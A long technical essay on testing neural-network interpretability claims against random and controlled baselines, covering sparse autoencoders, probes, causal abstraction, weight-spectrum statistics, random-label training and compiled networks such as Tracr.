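A large random dictionary can reconstruct data well without containing any of the true features. In 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions has a squared cosine of about 0.008 with any given vector. Picking 160 directions one after another, each the best fit for what remains, would leave $(1-0.008)^{160}$, or about 28%, of the squared length unexplained. The selected directions would therefore explain about 72%, even if the vector were pure Gaussian noise. A real encoder picks all its latents in a single step and does less well. With uniformly random decoder directions, it explained 43% of the variance in Gemma's activations.

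Korznikov and colleagues also tested reconstruction on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them.

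In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%. These were almost all the most common ones, which makes the result less damning than it looks. The probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common fraction $q$ of the features accounts for about

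$$1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

of all activations. For $q = 0.08$ that is 55%, and for $q = 0.43$ it is nearly 99%. TopK missed most of the features but hardly any of the activity. The version with equally common features is the stronger evidence, because there the other three designs had no rare features to blame.

TopK's success did not carry over to Gemma, where its partly random versions again came close to the fully trained one.

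#### Replies in defence of autoencoders

One possible defence is that latents work in groups, so testing them singly is unfair. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by probing with the best five latents together, and the best random baselines were still only 3% to 8% less accurate than trained autoencoders. The differences are larger when expressed as errors. In layer 12, the best baseline made a third more errors than the trained BatchTopK autoencoder (20% of examples against 15%). But researchers usually label and manipulate single latents, so defending latents only as groups would mean giving up much of what people want from the method.

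Some tests do distinguish trained transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues, who found that automatic label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders recovered meaningful structure from chess games much better with a trained transformer than with a random one. A chess concept such as a knight fork does not correspond to any one token, so a random network can't just pass it on from its input. Chess may therefore be a fairer test of learned features than text, where many concepts have their own word.

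Neither critical paper rejects autoencoders. Heap and colleagues say that a random network performs a simple computation, which an autoencoder may describe faithfully. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the evaluations and suggest that new designs should be required to beat the random baselines by a wide margin.

### Testing against randomised computation

Checking explanations on randomised networks goes back to Julius Adebayo and colleagues. In 2018 they showed that saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an input that matter most, can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised. Méloux and colleagues, who named their paper after the dead-salmon scan, turn this check into a formal test for any interpretation method.

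The researcher first chooses a statistic for how well an explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from the network's activations). The researcher then creates perhaps 100 random networks with the same architecture and runs the entire method on each, including any training the method involves, such as fitting the probe. The rank of the real network's statistic among the random ones gives the p-value. Retraining the probe matters because one fitted to the real network would fail on a random network even if that network held the same information.

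Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three kinds of probe. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the language model BERT did far better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. A probe that reads the average activation over a text can manage without a trained network. If the network merely passed on its token vectors $e_t$, the average would be

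$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t n_t\,e_t,$$

where $T$ is the length of the text and $n_t$ is how often token $t$ occurs. Even with random vectors, this is a compressed word count, from which a probe can learn that "awful" marks a bad review.

The second probe identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat simple guessing. The other layers may still contain the information, since tokens alone reveal a lot about parts of speech and the test measures only what the trained network adds to what a random one would pass on.

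The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. The random copies kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and a probe after the random layers still explained 38%. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies, so its layers had clearly learned something about geography. But the improvement was slight, and most of the location information was already in the embeddings.

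Even when a result is significant, more than one explanation may fit it. Méloux and colleagues give an example in which two internal units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If unused units are set to 0, circuits with only A, only B, or both all reproduce the output perfectly. A researcher could show that the A circuit fits far better than any circuit in a random network, then wrongly conclude that B does nothing. Testing more random networks would not reveal the mistake, but setting B to 1 when the input is 0 would, because the output changes.

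#### Causal abstraction

Interventions can also fail to rule out random networks. Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. They first find an alignment map that matches parts of the network's internal state to the algorithm's variables. In one test, they then replace part of the state with its value from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

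Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any network, even a random one, can be matched to any algorithm if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex. Roughly, if the internal state still distinguishes the inputs, a powerful enough map can work out which input produced it and compute the algorithm's variables itself, so the successful match would come from the map.

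Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps. That rules out the worst cases, but it assumes that networks encode their variables linearly, which is often part of what the researcher wants to find out. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the map may be. Running the same search on untrained networks, with the same kind of map, would at least measure how well the map can do without anything the network learned in training. If it does equally well on trained and untrained networks, its accuracy isn't evidence that training produced the algorithm.

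### Choosing how to randomise

How a researcher makes the random model can affect whether the trained model beats it. The random versions that Heap and colleagues used differ in what they keep from the trained model.

| Version | What it keeps | What could explain a difference from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialisation | Architecture, tokenizer and initial weight scale | Anything training changed, including the size of the weights |
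| Redraw with matched mean and variance | The average size of each trained matrix as well | The arrangement of the weights, or the shape of their distribution |
| The same redraw with trained embeddings | The learned geometry of the tokens as well | What the layers between the embedding and unembedding learned |
| Trained model with fresh noise for each token | All the trained weights | The loss of consistent, meaningful inputs |

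The scale of the weights matters because it determines how much of the original token survives. Suppose each of 32 layers adds a random vector $r$ times as long as the token's embedding. The final vector then has a cosine with the embedding of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 32r^2}},$$

which is 0.87 for $r = 0.1$ but only 0.17 for $r = 1$. A network that starts with small weights in its layers can therefore look full of single-token features simply because its layers do so little. In the Pythia experiments, the redrawn models resembled the trained ones more closely than the models at step 0 did, especially in how strongly the latents were active in larger models. Heap and colleagues think the matched weight sizes are the likely reason. A comparison with step 0 alone would have counted that difference as learned structure.

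Even the matched redraw removes unequal row scales and heavy tails, so either could explain a difference between the trained and redrawn networks that looks like a learned computation. To rule them out, a researcher could run the same autoencoder or probe on a copy of the trained network with its weights shuffled within rows.

Keeping the trained embeddings is the right choice for a claim about what the layers compute, as the geography probe shows. A comparison with a fully random model would have credited the trained model's final layer with the 38% that random layers pass on from the embeddings. That would be fair for a claim about the whole model, because training also produced the embeddings.

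Compute limits how many random versions anyone can try. With a single random network, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders took about 12 hours on one GPU, so 19 of that size would take nearly 230 hours for one layer. Probes need far less compute, so Méloux and colleagues could use 100 random networks.

They also recommend nulls that need less compute, such as reinitialising one block or applying a random rotation to the activations. The rotation would be useless for the linear probes in their experiments, because it preserves dot products, so a retrained probe would score the same on every rotated copy.

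## Tests on networks whose structure is known in advance

Random baselines miss two problems. A network can learn something and still have weights that look random, and training can create structure in the weights that is unrelated to the task. Comparing against more scrambled copies of the same weights won't reveal either problem. To detect them, researchers need networks trained on tasks where they already know what there is to learn, including tasks where there is nothing to learn.

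### Learning that looks like noise

In the example from Thamm and colleagues mentioned earlier, a student perfectly copies a random teacher, which is an extreme case of missed structure. Subtracting the student's initial weights doesn't reveal the structure either. The teacher's weights and the initial weights are independent random matrices, so their difference is another random matrix, with entries about 1.4 times as large.

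Comparing the student's weights with the teacher's would show that the student had learned. The entries of two independent 512-by-512 matrices have an expected correlation of zero, with a standard error of about 0.002, so even a correlation of 0.01 would stand out if both networks listed their neurons in the same order. A researcher who doesn't have the teacher could train several students from different starting weights and check whether they learn the same neurons.

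Lazy training, in which the weights barely move, is a more ordinary case. To produce it, Thamm and colleagues multiplied the network's outputs $z$ by a constant $c$ before the softmax and divided the loss by $c^2$. If $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ marks the correct class, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \frac{1}{c}\,(p-y)\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial W}.$$

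A large $c$ makes each weight update smaller but amplifies its effect on the predictions, so the network learns at about the same speed while its weights move roughly $1/c$ as far. To check that a network was lazy, the team replaced it with its linear approximation around the initial weights and found that the accuracy hardly changed.

Setting $c = 5$ gave the lazy network described earlier, which reached 50.4% accuracy while the spectrum of its second layer barely changed. That layer's singular vectors also looked random, with p-values close to 0.5 across the spectrum. The network was less accurate without what this layer had learned, but anyone who saw only these statistics would conclude that the layer was untrained.

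### Subtracting the initial weights

Thamm and colleagues address this by analysing the change $\delta W = W - W_0$, where $W_0$ holds the initial weights. In all three hidden layers of the lazy network, the singular vectors of $\delta W$ with the largest singular values departed clearly from randomness.

Subtracting the initial weights works because it removes most of the noise that hides the learned pattern. In the 512-by-512 layer, the initial entries have a standard deviation of 0.044, and a learned pattern needs a strength of about 1 to produce an outlier. Suppose training adds a pattern of strength 0.3, plus noise a twentieth the size of the initial weights. The pattern produces no outlier in $W$, but in $\delta W$ it appears at 0.31, well above the noise, which ends at about 0.10.

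The change in a weight matrix during training, $\delta W$, needs its own null model. Thamm and colleagues found that the gaps between the singular values of $\delta W$ still followed the Wigner surmise, but its spectrum did not have the Marchenko-Pastur shape. A singular value of $\delta W$ above the Marchenko-Pastur edge is therefore weak evidence of learning.

Weight decay causes another problem because it shrinks the initial weights during training. If it halves them, $W - W_0$ still contains half the original noise with its sign reversed. Subtracting $bW_0$ instead, with $b$ chosen to make the remainder as small as possible, removes most of that noise. Thamm and colleagues trained these networks without weight decay, so they could subtract $W_0$ directly.

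Many published models come without their initial weights, though developers who kept the code and the random seed can often regenerate them. For a fine-tuned model, the pretrained weights are the right ones to subtract if the question is what fine-tuning changed. An early checkpoint also works, but subtracting it removes anything the network had already learned by then. Subtracting a fresh matrix drawn from the same initial distribution would add more noise, because it wouldn't cancel the original noise. If none of the usable options is available, as with the AlexNet and VGG networks that Thamm and colleagues downloaded, a weak learned pattern may be impossible to separate from the noise.

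### Training on random labels

A clear signal in $\delta W$ shows only that training changed the weights in an organised way. To test whether the change is related to the task, researchers can train the same network on the same images with random labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that networks can fit random labels perfectly without any change to the training settings.

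The test compares an untrained network with one trained on random labels and one trained on real labels. The two trained networks share their starting weights, images and optimiser. If a structure appears in both of them but not in the untrained network, training produced it, but it can't depend on how the labels relate to the images. Structure that appears only with real labels is much more likely to be related to the task.

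A network trained on random labels is an imperfect control because memorising them takes longer and may require larger weights. Either could cause a difference between the trained networks, so they should at least have the same training loss. Data augmentation, which adds shifted or mirrored copies of each image, also spoils the control because it teaches the network which changes to ignore, even when the labels are random.

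#### First-layer weights follow the data

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that training on random labels aligns the principal components of the first layer's weights with those of the data. The proof uses a symmetry argument and assumes Gaussian inputs and initial weights with no preferred direction.

Take inputs with two coordinates, along the data's two principal axes. Flip the sign of the first coordinate in every input and in every first-layer weight vector. No dot product changes, so training takes mirror-image steps. The flipped inputs and initial weights were just as likely as the originals, and random labels don't depend on the inputs. The trained weights $(w_1, w_2)$ and $(-w_1, w_2)$ are therefore equally likely, and

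$$\mathbb{E}[w_1w_2] = -\mathbb{E}[w_1w_2] = 0 .$$

With no covariance between the two axes, the principal axes of the data are also principal axes of the weights. Real labels break the symmetry, because flipping a coordinate changes which inputs go with which label.

Untrained weights satisfy the same equation, but only because they vary equally in every direction. Training makes the variances unequal. Maennel and colleagues found that as the data's variance along an axis increases, the weights' variance along that axis first rises and then falls. They suggest that the network learns faster along directions where the data vary more, up to the point where the directions with the largest variance would dominate the others.

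The theorem describes an average over many training runs on Gaussian data, so the team also tested real images. They measured misalignment by

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\sqrt{(v_i^\top \Sigma_w v_i)(v_i^\top \Sigma_w^{-1} v_i)} - d ,$$

where $v_1, \ldots, v_d$ are the principal axes of small image patches and $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the filters. The score is zero when every $v_i$ is also a principal axis of the filters. On CIFAR-10 it stayed far below the score for a random set of axes throughout training, with random *and* real labels. Maennel and colleagues think real labels behave like random ones here because a patch of 3 by 3 pixels reveals almost nothing about what the whole image shows.

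A match between weights and data is therefore not evidence of task structure. This also applies to a later measurement by Max Staats, a co-author of Thamm and colleagues, who found that singular vectors in language models overlap with the principal directions of the activations. Checkpoints showed that training produced the overlap, but training on meaningless targets might produce some of it too. The evidence that those directions matter to the model comes from the experiments that removed them.

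Structure that contains no information about the labels can still be useful. In one setup, Maennel and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on 20,000 randomly labelled images. It then learned the real labels of 25,000 other images faster than a fresh network did, even after they had restored its original weight norms. In another setup, the pretrained network learned more slowly than a fresh one because many neurons in its later layers had stopped responding. They also calculated starting weights for a small convolutional network from the images alone. After 100 training steps, its test accuracy was 40%, compared with 31% from an ordinary random start.

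### Spectra after real and random labels

Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, made the three-way comparison for spectra using small fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits. Both trained versions fitted more than 99% of their training labels, but test accuracy was 98.3% with real labels and 9.9% with shuffled ones. The table describes the first weight matrix (784 by 512).

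| Measure | Untrained | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues above the initial upper edge | 0% | 6.4% | 76% |
| Tail index (lower means heavier) | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Effective rank, as a share of the maximum | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Distance from the best Marchenko-Pastur fit | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Average ratio of neighbouring gaps | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Outliers are usually interpreted as learned structure. By that measure, the network that learned nothing general would have about twelve times as much structure as the one that learned to read digits. Some of those outliers may come from overall growth of the weights, since Loftus kept the edge at its initial position. But growth can't explain the distance from the best fit, because the fitted curve can stretch, so memorisation did reshape this spectrum more than learning the task did.

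Training lowered the tail index from 6.5 to 3.5 with shuffled labels and to 2.1 with real ones, so about two-thirds of the drop with real labels did not require any information from the labels. Judging by its value before training, this index is one lower than the exponent $\alpha$ of the eigenvalue density, so the two are not directly comparable.

The ratio of neighbouring gaps was the same in all three networks. Loftus attributes this partly to training making only small changes to the random starting matrix, but that can't be the whole explanation because 76% of the eigenvalues have left their initial range. A better explanation is that neighbouring singular values repel each other in almost any matrix without separate blocks.

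The effect on rank depends on the layer. In a convolutional network's large fully connected layer, effective rank fell from 0.985 to 0.691 with real labels, but only from 0.984 to 0.933 with shuffled ones. This is the reverse of the order in the table. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, also found lower rank with true labels in the middle layers of a fully connected network, and qualitatively similar results in a VGG and an LSTM (a network that processes sequences step by step). A low effective rank in a single layer therefore can't show that a network learned a rule instead of memorising.

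#### A measure of label noise

Loftus also replaced between 0% and 100% of the digit labels with random ones, in 21 equal steps. The tail index of a middle layer accounted for 98.4% of the variation in test accuracy at noise levels left out of the fit, while the best measure based on weight norms accounted for 14.9%. But the noise level controls both the tail and the accuracy in this experiment, so any statistic that changes steadily with noise would predict accuracy well.

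Loftus then kept the labels clean and varied the width, depth, learning rate and weight decay across 180 configurations. The tail index now accounted for 16.7% of the variation, less than the 21.9% for the plain weight norm. The index can distinguish networks trained the same way on cleaner or noisier labels, but it is a poor way to compare networks trained differently.

A statistic can predict test performance even when there is no rule to learn. Wilson and colleagues trained a network on permuted labels, and their free energy correlated with test loss at 0.82 over the course of training. The best possible prediction for every image was a 10% probability for each class, so the test loss measured only how far the network's predictions were from those probabilities.

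These comparisons cover spectra, not kurtosis. Training on random targets would probably still produce the large residual-stream coordinates that Adam creates, since the optimiser's preferred axes don't depend on the labels. For the kurtosis of a neuron's token scores, the equivalent control would be a language model trained to predict tokens paired at random with their contexts. Such a model could still learn which tokens are common, so high kurtosis in its neurons' scores might reflect word frequency.

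### Outliers that carry no signal

A known teacher makes it possible to check which directions in the weights carry information about the target. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, used a teacher that depends on a single direction $\xi$ in a 1,000-dimensional input. The student had 1,000 hidden neurons and trained on one fresh example at a time. They split each neuron's input weights into a part along $\xi$ and a remainder perpendicular to it,

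$$f_i = m_i\,\xi + f_i^{\perp}.$$

The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, so the remainder receives no information about the target. After 2,000 steps, its largest eigenvalue was 63.3, whereas the initial random spectrum ended at 4. Outliers can therefore reflect something other than what the network has learned about the task.

The outliers come from the way neurons share errors. For an input $x$, the network makes one prediction error $e$, and neuron $i$ moves along $x$ by an amount proportional to

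$$e\,a_i\,\sigma'(f_i\cdot x),$$

where $a_i$ is its output weight and $\sigma'$ is the slope of its activation function. All the neurons move along the same input by related amounts. Over many steps this makes their weights correlated, even in directions that are irrelevant to the target. Random labels also produce shared errors, so a network trained on them should develop similar outliers.

The largest outlier's variance is about 5.5% of the whole remainder's variance, but about 40% of the useful part's. Fixing the remainder's directions at their starting values improved test performance, which fits Demir and Doğan's theory that the outliers add harmful variation to the predictions. However, this also stopped the remainder from growing, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the outliers.

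With other known teachers, the outliers do contain signal. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) describes students trained on the same teacher with three optimisers. Full-batch gradient descent left the spectrum unchanged, stochastic gradient descent produced one outlier, and Adam produced a heavy tail. The top 100 singular directions of the heavy-tailed network aligned with the teacher's directions, and that network also generalised best. The size of an outlier therefore doesn't show whether it contains task information.

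### Planting a signal

A positive control measures how often a method finds structure that is definitely there. For a weight matrix $W$, a researcher can choose random unit vectors $u$ and $v$ and run the full analysis on

$$W + \theta\,uv^\top .$$

Repeating this with many pairs $u, v$ at each strength $\theta$ gives a detection rate, and the rate at $\theta = 0$ is the false-positive rate. A trained matrix usually has outliers already, so an outlier should count as a detection only if it is new and its singular vectors resemble $u$ and $v$.

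In the 4,096-by-1,024 random matrix used earlier, noise pushes the largest singular value above 1.927 in about one draw in a hundred. With 1.927 as the cut-off, the test should detect a planted signal of strength 0.8 no more often than it flags pure noise. A signal of strength 1.3 produces an outlier near 2.03, which the test should almost never miss. Failing to detect the signal at 0.8 is not a reason to look for a better test of the same matrix. *On the detection of low rank matrices in the high-dimensional regime* (Chevreuil and Loubaton, 2018) proves that, for square matrices of complex Gaussian noise, no test becomes reliable below the critical strength as the matrix grows.

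The planted signal also has to suit the statistic being tested. With $\theta = 1$ and both vectors spread over all coordinates, the signal changes a typical entry by only 0.0005, and the kurtosis of the entries stays at 3. If $u$ and $v$ each lie on a single coordinate axis, a signal of the same strength is a single entry of size 1 and raises the kurtosis to about 4.5. Both signals have the same expected effect on the singular values, but a kurtosis test that detects the single-entry signal could miss every spread-out one.

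Most published tests of this kind add known signals to artificial noise. Nishikawa and colleagues added two signals, of strengths 3 and 2, where the critical strength was 0.84, and averaged over 100 noise matrices. The squared cosines between the recovered and true singular vectors were about 0.94 and 0.86, so both signals were easy to find. The formula for these values gives 0.33 at strength 1, so the experiment provides little evidence about the borderline singular values on which thresholding methods disagree.

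*Consistency of invariance-based randomization tests* (2021) comes closer to measuring detection rates. It evaluates how often randomisation tests detect a planted signal (their power), including in heavy-tailed noise. For low-rank signals, it assumes that each column of the noise is equally likely to point in any direction. A researcher can then build the null by rotating each column separately, which preserves the columns' lengths but destroys the relations between them. This would avoid mistaking unequal column scales in a weight matrix for a learned pattern.

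A planted signal can also affect the singular vectors that remain in the bulk. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) found that the bulk vectors of trained networks fit the random prediction too well, with p-values averaging above the expected 0.5. Adding a rank-10 matrix to a 1,024-by-512 random matrix reproduced the effect. The added entries had a nonzero mean, so one strong singular vector was nearly constant. The other vectors must be perpendicular to it, so their entries average almost exactly zero and look more Gaussian than those of independent random vectors. In trained networks, the vectors' entries averaged closer to zero than expected with 0%, 40% and 100% label noise, so this effect of training doesn't require informative labels either.

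### Networks built to run a known program

A planted pattern has a known strength but no function, so researchers need a network with a known algorithm to test whether a statistic finds parts that do something. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes how to get one by compiling a program into weights or by training an ordinary network to follow a chosen explanation.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short human-readable programs into transformer weights. These programs do things like count tokens, sort a list or check parentheses. Because the network's computation is known in advance, a researcher can check whether an interpretation of it is right.

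Compiled weights are far too easy a test for some statistics. The compiler gives each variable in the program its own coordinates, so the matrices consist mostly of zeros. A 64-by-64 matrix with ten entries of 1 and zeros elsewhere has a kurtosis of about 407. Any method that looks for heavy tails or alignment with the axes would pass, but that wouldn't show that the method could find an algorithm in a trained network.

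Rotating the residual stream of a compiled network, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would make the test harder. The program would stay the same, but rows that held a single 1 would lose their high kurtosis. If a method found the program before the rotation but missed it afterwards, it would have been detecting the compiler's choice of axes.

Because Tracr's weights are so unrealistic, *InterpBench* (2024) provides transformers trained to implement known circuits, with weights and activations similar to those of naturally trained models. They are meant for scoring methods that search for circuits, but they would also suit a test of weight statistics. A researcher could compute the kurtosis or the number of outliers for every component, then compare how often a component inside the known circuit scores higher than one outside it with the 50% expected from an uninformative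 statistic.
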